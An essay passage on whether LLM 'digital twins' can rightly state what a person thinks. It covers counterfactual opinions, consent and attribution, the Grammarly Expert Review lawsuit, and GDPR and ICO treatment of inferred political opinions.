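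Specifying the situation may not settle what a person would have said. On the philosopher David Lewis's 1970s account of counterfactuals, "if she had been asked, she would have said yes" is true only if she says yes in all the possible situations most like the real one. If she says yes in some of them and no in others, "she would have said yes" and "she would have said no" are both false, and it is true only that she might have said either.

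People often have an answer to a question they have never considered. Maria may be strongly inclined to support a tax on empty flats even if nobody has asked her about one, and on dispositional accounts of belief that inclination is already a fact about her. She knows what flats and taxes are, and would need only a moment to reply. Jane Austen, if asked about computers, would first have to learn what a computer is, and her reaction could depend on who explained it. The more a person would have to learn before answering, the less their existing dispositions settle the answer.

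There was probably a fact about whether Maria, in intensive care, would have accepted a ventilator, even if nobody can now discover it, but there may be no fact about what Austen would have thought of AI.

Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, consider it too demanding to require a twin to give exactly the reply the person would have given. Replies vary with a person's physical state and recent conversations, and in most cases nobody could check whether the twin's reply matched. The least demanding interpretation of "digital twin" they discuss requires only that the person or others who know them could plausibly recognise the output as theirs. This can be tested, but the test would measure whether a reply sounds like Austen rather than whether she would have given it.

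### Extrapolate, give a range or decline

A system that extrapolates gives the single answer the evidence seems to favour. In *Northanger Abbey*, Austen defended novels against people who looked down on them. One could extrapolate that she would defend the novelist's skill against machine-written novels, or that she would mock critics who dismiss such novels without reading them. When the same evidence supports opposite conclusions, a single answer mostly reflects the bias of the model or its designer.

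A system can instead give a range. For Maria, it might report that 55 to 75% of people with similar records wanted a ventilator in her situation. Researchers can check whether such figures are accurate for people who can still answer. No such check exists for Austen, and running the persona 100 times would only measure how much the model's answers vary. A more useful range would show how her reply depends on the assumptions, such as whether she had heard a five-minute explanation or spent a year reading.

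A system that declines to answer can still help. Marchegiani proposes a patient preference retriever, which searches a patient's messages and posts for relevant statements and shows them word for word, with the date, source and context. Her family can then see, for example, that a remark about ventilators was ten years old, or that she made it just after visiting a dying friend. The system still has to choose which statements to show and judge whether each supports or opposes the treatment, so it can mislead. But the family can check its choices against the original messages, which they can't do with a fine-tuned model's answer.

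The best response depends on whether someone has to act. The doctors can't postpone the decision about Maria's ventilator, since withholding the ventilator is also a decision. They need her own words if there are any, and otherwise an estimate that is labelled as based on other people. No one has to act on Austen's opinion of AI, so the museum loses little if its persona declines to give one. It could show the visitor the passage from *Northanger Abbey* and explain that she left no opinion about machines that write.

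## Consent, attribution and the right to correct

Maria may object to a description of her view even if it is accurate. She may never have agreed to let a company study her, or she may have agreed to the study but not to having the result published in a newspaper.

### Four permissions

A company that describes Maria's views may need her permission to use her data, build a model of her, test the model against her own answers, and publish the model's output under her name. She could reasonably grant some of these permissions and refuse others. She might let a pollster keep her survey answers but object to a digital twin that answers questions nobody has asked her. Or she might enjoy arguing with a twin in private but refuse to let anyone quote it.

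Each permission also has a scope. Olteanu and colleagues distinguish control over whether a system imitates someone, what it imitates about her, how developers build it, what people use it for and who can interact with it. A person might decide one of these herself, be consulted on another and have no say in a third.

A new use can require new permission even if the data and the model stay the same. In *Cognitive Digital Twins*, Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) imagine a clinic that models a patient to predict how he would respond to different treatments. They argue that nobody should use the model to classify him as an insurance risk without fresh consent and review.

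### Volunteers and public posts

Participants in the interview study by Park and colleagues knew they were taking part in research and could drop out. Other researchers simulate people from existing posts, so nobody has to agree to take part.

In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could predict how individual users would reply to a post or news article, using 650 people in each of three languages. For the English data, they started with 100 politically active accounts on X and collected up to 3,200 posts from each account that those accounts followed. For each person tested, a language model read up to 30 replies and wrote a short biography, including a "worldview" section on ideologies and group loyalties. Other models then used the biography, earlier replies or both to predict the person's latest reply.

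Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, used more than 3 million posts from the official accounts of members of Congress. They had a model write posts in each member's name about 13 pieces of legislation, then used those posts to predict how members had voted. The median accuracy was 87%, although for some bills, assuming that everyone voted with their party would have been more accurate.

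The case for having a model describe people's views without their consent is much stronger for members of Congress than for the X users. Members hold public office, and voters have good reason to want to know how they will vote. Even so, the dataset includes some deleted posts, which members may have wanted to withdraw. Most of the X users were not answerable to voters, and replying to a stranger's post does not mean agreeing to have a model describe your ideology. But Schwager and colleagues removed usernames from the examples they printed, so they did not publish a model's words under anyone's name.

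### The validation dilemma

Helm and colleagues could check their predictions without collecting anything private, because votes in Congress are public. Maria's votes are secret, so to show that a twin describes her accurately, a company has to ask for more of the information that she may want to keep to herself. If it doesn't ask, it risks attributing views to her that she doesn't hold.

A reliable test of one person takes a lot of data. If a twin is right about 70% of the time, the margin of error on its measured accuracy with $n$ hidden answers is roughly

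$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{n}}$$

Maria would have to answer about 81 questions to bring this down to 10 percentage points, and about 323 to bring it down to 5. Measuring her retest agreement would double the number of answers.

Some mistakes are visible only in data from another part of a person's life. Bonagiri and colleagues give the example of a twin that infers a worker's values from emails she wrote to her superiors under time pressure. It might predict her other work emails very well, but someone would need to know what she says to her friends to discover that it had mistaken deference for agreement.

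One way to limit the intrusion is consent by sample. The company picks some of its subjects at random, asks their permission to test their twins, and assumes that the results hold for everyone else. The people who refuse may be harder to predict, though. If a share $c$ of the sample agrees and the twins are right about them with accuracy $A_c$, the accuracy $A$ for the whole sample lies somewhere in the range

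$$cA_c \;\le\; A \;\le\; cA_c + (1-c)$$

If 60% of people agree and accuracy among them is 75%, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. If 90% agree, the range narrows to between 67.5% and 77.5%. These ranges cover the extremes, where the AI is wrong about everyone who refuses or right about all of them. In the interview study, simulations were 4.5 points less accurate for people who dropped out than for those who stayed. If the same gap separates people who refuse from those who agree, overall accuracy with 60% agreeing would be 73.2%. But those dropouts had agreed to start, and people who refuse from the outset may be more unusual.

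Testing only on volunteers is easier but gives weaker evidence. If a company advertises for testers, it can't calculate this range because it doesn't know how many people saw the advertisement and ignored it. People who enjoy sharing their opinions are likely to be over-represented, and they may also have supplied the richest data.

A third option is to publish only totals, such as "58% of the twins of tenants favour the cap". This avoids attributing a view to any named tenant, unless the group is tiny or the total is close to 100%, but it also hides errors about individuals. Even if the company skips consent, totals have their own selection bias if it leaves out small groups to protect privacy, or people with too little data to model. Schwager and colleagues, for instance, excluded anyone with fewer than four replies, so their results don't cover people who rarely post.

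A company could also let Maria mark her twin's predictions herself. She would answer 81 questions on her own phone, then see the predictions and send back only the number that were right. The company would have to trust her count, but it would learn how accurate her twin is without learning her answers.

### "She said", "she holds" and "a model predicts she would say"

Attribution means presenting a statement or position as belonging to a named person. The wording determines what would make the attribution false.

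| Statement | What it claims |
|---|---|
| "Maria said she opposes the cap." | She made this statement on some occasion |
| "Maria opposes the cap." | She holds this view |
| "A model gives a 70% chance that Maria would say she opposes the cap." | The model produced this estimate |

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 voters a 70% chance of saying that they oppose the cap. Nobody has asked them, but if someone did, all would answer sincerely and 700 would say they oppose it. The predictions are then well calibrated, and a campaign can sensibly use them to decide whom to visit.

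If the campaign drops the qualifier and writes "opposes the cap" beside every name, it makes 300 false statements about people's views. If it writes "said they oppose the cap", all 1,000 statements are false, including those about the 700 people whose views the model guessed correctly. The number of false statements rises because the campaign is making a different claim, not because the model is less accurate.

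The qualifier can disappear without anyone intending to deceive. An analyst may round 0.70 up to "oppose" to make a spreadsheet easier to sort. A canvasser then reads the column as a record of past conversations, and a volunteer writing the newsletter lists Maria among the cap's opponents.

Model output also doesn't always sound like a probability. In one of Schwager and colleagues' examples, someone complains about a meeting that could have been an email. The real user replied with a laugh and "Story of my life." The fine-tuned model predicted "You should be grateful you have a job." This error barely affects the average over 650 test items, but showing the prediction under the user's name would attribute to them a rude remark they never made.

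### Grammarly's Expert Review

In August 2025 the writing assistant Grammarly launched Expert Review, which gave paying users AI-generated advice linked to well-known writers, including the journalist Julia Angwin. Her *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, says the feature displayed the message "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", then placed her name beside short comments on users' text. Users who clicked on a comment saw a longer suggestion "inspired" by her. Angwin alleges that Superhuman never asked her or hundreds of others for permission.

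Newton reports in *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will* that the company did include a disclaimer, a few hundred words into a support page, stating that the references to experts did not indicate their endorsement. Newton, another of the journalists named, tried the feature and received a suggestion under the name of Kara Swisher that was nothing like the advice Swisher gives, and Newton knows her editing well.

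The attribution "inspired by" could mean that the model had drawn on Angwin's published work or that she would give similar advice. A reader who sees her name beside a comment may assume that she was involved. Angwin disputes the prediction that she would give similar advice. The Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly* quotes her objection to one suggestion, to add an anecdote about a fictional person. She said that doing so in a news article would be "a deception that could end my career as a journalist".

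Superhuman first offered to remove experts who emailed to opt out, but, as PC Gamer's *First Grammarly cloned me without permission* points out, the company did not tell experts it was using their names. On 11 March 2026, the day Angwin sued, the company announced it was disabling the feature. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, apologised and acknowledged "valid critical feedback" from experts who felt misrepresented. He also said the legal claims were without merit.

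The same article describes an alternative from a company called Rebind. The philosopher John Kaag spent 30 hours recording commentary on Thoreau's *Walden* for the company, which has a contract to use his words. Its chatbot fits them into conversations with readers. The words are correctly attributed to Kaag, though a quotation can still mislead out of context.

Angwin's main legal claims do not depend on whether the advice was good. Section 50 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which the complaint quotes, forbids using a living person's name or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. In July 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) allowed two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, to pursue claims under this law against Lovo, a company they accuse of cloning their voices with AI. The court did not decide whether Lovo had broken the law.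 If Angwin's reading of the law is right, even a perfect imitation of her editing would need her consent.

Newton adds that anyone can ask an ordinary chatbot to edit a text as Casey Newton would, and it will do so without a disclaimer. But in that case the user chooses the name and knows the request went to a machine, whereas Superhuman chose the names itself and sold the result.

### Inferred opinions under data-protection law

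Most people can't claim that their name sells subscriptions, but those in Europe may get more help from data-protection law. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers any information relating to an identifiable living person. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Article 9 allows organisations to process data revealing political opinions only under listed exceptions, such as explicit consent.

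An Austrian case tested whether this protection extends to guesses. Austria's postal company had used statistical methods to estimate which political parties individuals were likely to favour. The country's data-protection authority decided that these estimates were data about political opinions and that the company had no legal basis for processing them, as the EDPB's *Austrian Data Protection Authority finalises investigation into Österreichische Post AG* (2019) explains. (The EDPB is the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators.)

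The defence argued that a probability is not personal data, because people have a right to correct their personal data and nobody can correct a probability (Mondaq, *Developments in Austrian Case Law*). If a company estimates that Maria has a 70% chance of favouring a party and she says she dislikes it, her reply doesn't show that 70% was the wrong estimate given the company's evidence.

The courts rejected the conclusion. One reason, according to BDK Advokati's *Austria*, was that the estimates affected how organisations treated people, since some received a party's marketing and others did not. GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling* describes the later judgment confirming the special protection for inferred party preferences.

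This matters for digital twins because the law can protect Maria even from a description that barely distinguishes her from other people. "Maria probably supports the cap, like most renters" may contain nothing specific to her, but it still attaches a political opinion to her name.

Article 9 has an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". The letter Maria signed probably qualifies, so a newspaper could record that she signed it. It is much less clear that the exception covers what a model infers from the letter about her party or her view of a housing tax, since she made neither public.

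### Correcting an inference that nobody can check

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected and incomplete data completed, "including by means of providing a supplementary statement". The right to complete data suits descriptions of opinions well. If a company records that Maria opposes rent caps, she could add that she would support caps that apply only to large landlords, without having to prove that the original entry was false.

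It is harder to say when an inferred opinion is inaccurate. Some scholars think only facts can be accurate or inaccurate, which would put opinions and inferences about people outside the accuracy principle. IAPP's *Why the accuracy principle should apply to opinions* describes this view and argues against it.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the UK's version of the GDPR, distinguishes two meanings of accuracy in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023). Statistical accuracy is how often a system gets the right answer, while accuracy in data-protection law means that a record must not be "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". A system that is wrong about some people can therefore comply, as long as its records present its outputs as "statistically informed guesses" and state where they came from. The ICO has been reviewing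 this guidance since a new data law came into force in June 2025, but its *How do we ensure the accuracy of personal information in our profiling tools?* repeats the advice on labelling and requires organisations to give people a way to challenge what a tool has recorded about them.

The ICO also says that ground truth may be "unattainable" when a system classifies something subjective. It warns that such a system can look highly accurate when it only reproduces the average opinion of the people who labelled its test data. The remedy is again to record that the output is not an objective fact, and to take this into account in any decision based on the output.

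So the regulator checks whether the record is marked as a guess, without trying to establish what Maria thinks. This is practical and deals directly with the missing qualifier, but a company could follow the labelling rule and still hold a poor guess about her. The ICO separately requires guesses to be accurate enough for their purpose. That standard applies to the system as a whole, so it gives Maria little help if the system is usually right but wrong about her.

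The ICO advises that a recorded opinion is not inaccurate just because the person it concerns disagrees with it, as long as it is clearly marked as an opinion. This makes sense for a doctor's opinion of a patient, but less so when the record describes the person's own opinion. If Maria says that she opposes the cap, her statement is some of the best evidence of her view, although people sometimes endorse wrong descriptions of their views. An organisation that still refuses to change its record should at least follow the ICO's suggestion to note that she disputes it, and why.

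Dates can settle some disputes. The ICO's guidance for journalists, *Use accurate personal information*, explains that new facts do not make an old record inaccurate if it is clearly part of an archive. A newspaper can keep "Maria signed a letter supporting the cap in March" in its archive after she changes her mind. The guidance also says that obvious parody is unlikely to breach the accuracy principle, because readers can tell it is deliberately false.

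A corrected record may not stay correct. If the company changes "supports" to "opposes" in Maria's file but doesn't change the model, the model may produce "supports" again the next day. Even Habermolt's correction tools leave opinions already submitted elsewhere unchanged. Bonagiri and colleagues argue that people should be able to inspect, correct and retire a model of themselves. They also want records that show whether a statement came from the person, the model, someone using the model or an institution acting on its output. Without such records, Maria can't tell whose mistake she needs to correct.

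### Whether an accurate simulation wrongs anyone

A company might reply that these rules exist to prevent mistakes and leaks, so a good enough simulation wouldn't need Maria's consent. The argument goes like this:

1. A simulation wrongs the person it represents only if it misrepresents her or reveals something private about her.
2. An accurate simulation does not misrepresent her.
3. A simulation built only from public material reveals nothing private about her.
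4. So an accurate simulation built only from public material does not wrong her.

The second premise holds only if the attribution is also accurate. A twin that posts "I oppose the cap" from an account in Maria's name may state her view correctly, but it gives readers the false impression that she wrote the post.

The third premise leaves out inference. Helm and colleagues predicted votes from public posts, and the same method could estimate how a private citizen votes in a secret ballot. The conclusion drawn from Maria's public posts was not itself public. Greater accuracy makes this problem worse, so a company that improves its simulation to satisfy the second premise also makes the third less likely to be true.

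One objection to the first premise is that people should control what is said in their name. Suppose Maria has told everyone that she opposes the cap, and a model correctly predicts that she would sign a public letter against it. The organisers add her name without asking. They have wronged her, even though they haven't misstated her opinion or revealed a secret, because signing is an act she should choose for herself, and she may have reasons not to sign this week.

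Defenders of the argument can respond that nobody has complete control over how others describe them. Biographers, reporters and friends all say what they think someone believes, and politicians would escape a lot of scrutiny if they could veto such descriptions. This reply supports describing Maria without her consent in some circumstances, but not speaking as her. The permission to publish under her name is therefore the hardest of the four to do without.

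The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm use the term digital duplicates for "partial, at least semi-autonomous, digital recreations of real people". *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (Kozlovski and Makhortykh, 2025) quotes Danaher and Nyholm's test for when it is permissible to make and use one. The person must give informed consent to the duplicate's creation and continued use. The duplicate must have at least some small positive value, people who deal with it must know what it is, and someone must take suitable steps to reduce harm. There must also be no reason to think the situation calls for the real person to be present.

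Accuracy is not one of the conditions in Danaher and Nyholm's principle, although a badly inaccurate duplicate could fail the condition about harm. An accurate simulation made without consent still fails. But the conditions are sufficient for a duplicate to be permissible, not necessary, so a duplicate that fails them isn't necessarily wrong. The simulated Congress might be defensible on other grounds, such as the public's interest in how its representatives vote.

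Under the condition about presence, even consent and perfect accuracy are sometimes not enough. Kozlovski and Makhortykh discuss a Google advertisement in which a father asks a chatbot to help his daughter write a fan letter to an athlete. Critics objected that the point of a fan letter is that the fan writes it. An apology from Maria's twin would have the same defect, however closely it matched the one she would have written.

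Kozlovski and Makhortykh ask what people need to know before they can consent to being duplicated, and whether they can later withdraw. If Maria withdraws, a company can delete her twin, but it can't make readers forget what they have already learned from it. Kozlovski and Makhortykh also raise the possibility that nobody can truly consent to being duplicated, just as nobody can truly consent to slavery. That seems too strong for a twin that answers surveys and that she can switch off, but more plausible for one that would speak for her permanently.

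### Consent for the dead

The dead can't grant permission, test a description or correct it, and the law often gives them less protection. The GDPR does not apply to their personal data, although member states may make their own rules. Expert Review also offered advice in the name of the astronomer Carl Sagan, who died in 1996. Section 50 of New York's law protects only living people, so anyone objecting on Sagan's behalf would need to rely on a different law.

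Relatives can hold legal rights over a dead person's letters and recordings, and they may know a great deal about what the person would have wanted. They are the obvious people to ask for consent, but Kozlovski and Makhortykh point out that they might use a duplicate to promote a cause the dead person opposed. If Maria opposed the cap until she died, "Maria supports the cap" is false even if her sister gives permission to say it.

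People can decide some of this while they are alive. The Holocaust survivor Pinchas Gutter recorded answers for *Dimensions in Testimony*, a project of the Shoah Foundation. When a visitor asks a question, the system looks for the closest recorded answer and plays it. The system may choose an answer that doesn't fit the question, but the words are Gutter's own.

A language model trained on the same recordings could answer questions that nobody put to Gutter. Its answers would be predictions of what he would have said rather than things he said, and an invented detail in testimony about genocide could also help people who deny it happened. Consent to record answers doesn't cover this use. A survivor who wants to allow it would have to give permission for a model as well, and could test its answers while still able to say which ones are wrong.

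Maria could do the same before she falls ill. She might let a hospital use her messages to build a model that would advise her family about treatment. She could check the model's predictions herself, and forbid anyone to use it for politics or to publish anything in her name after her death.
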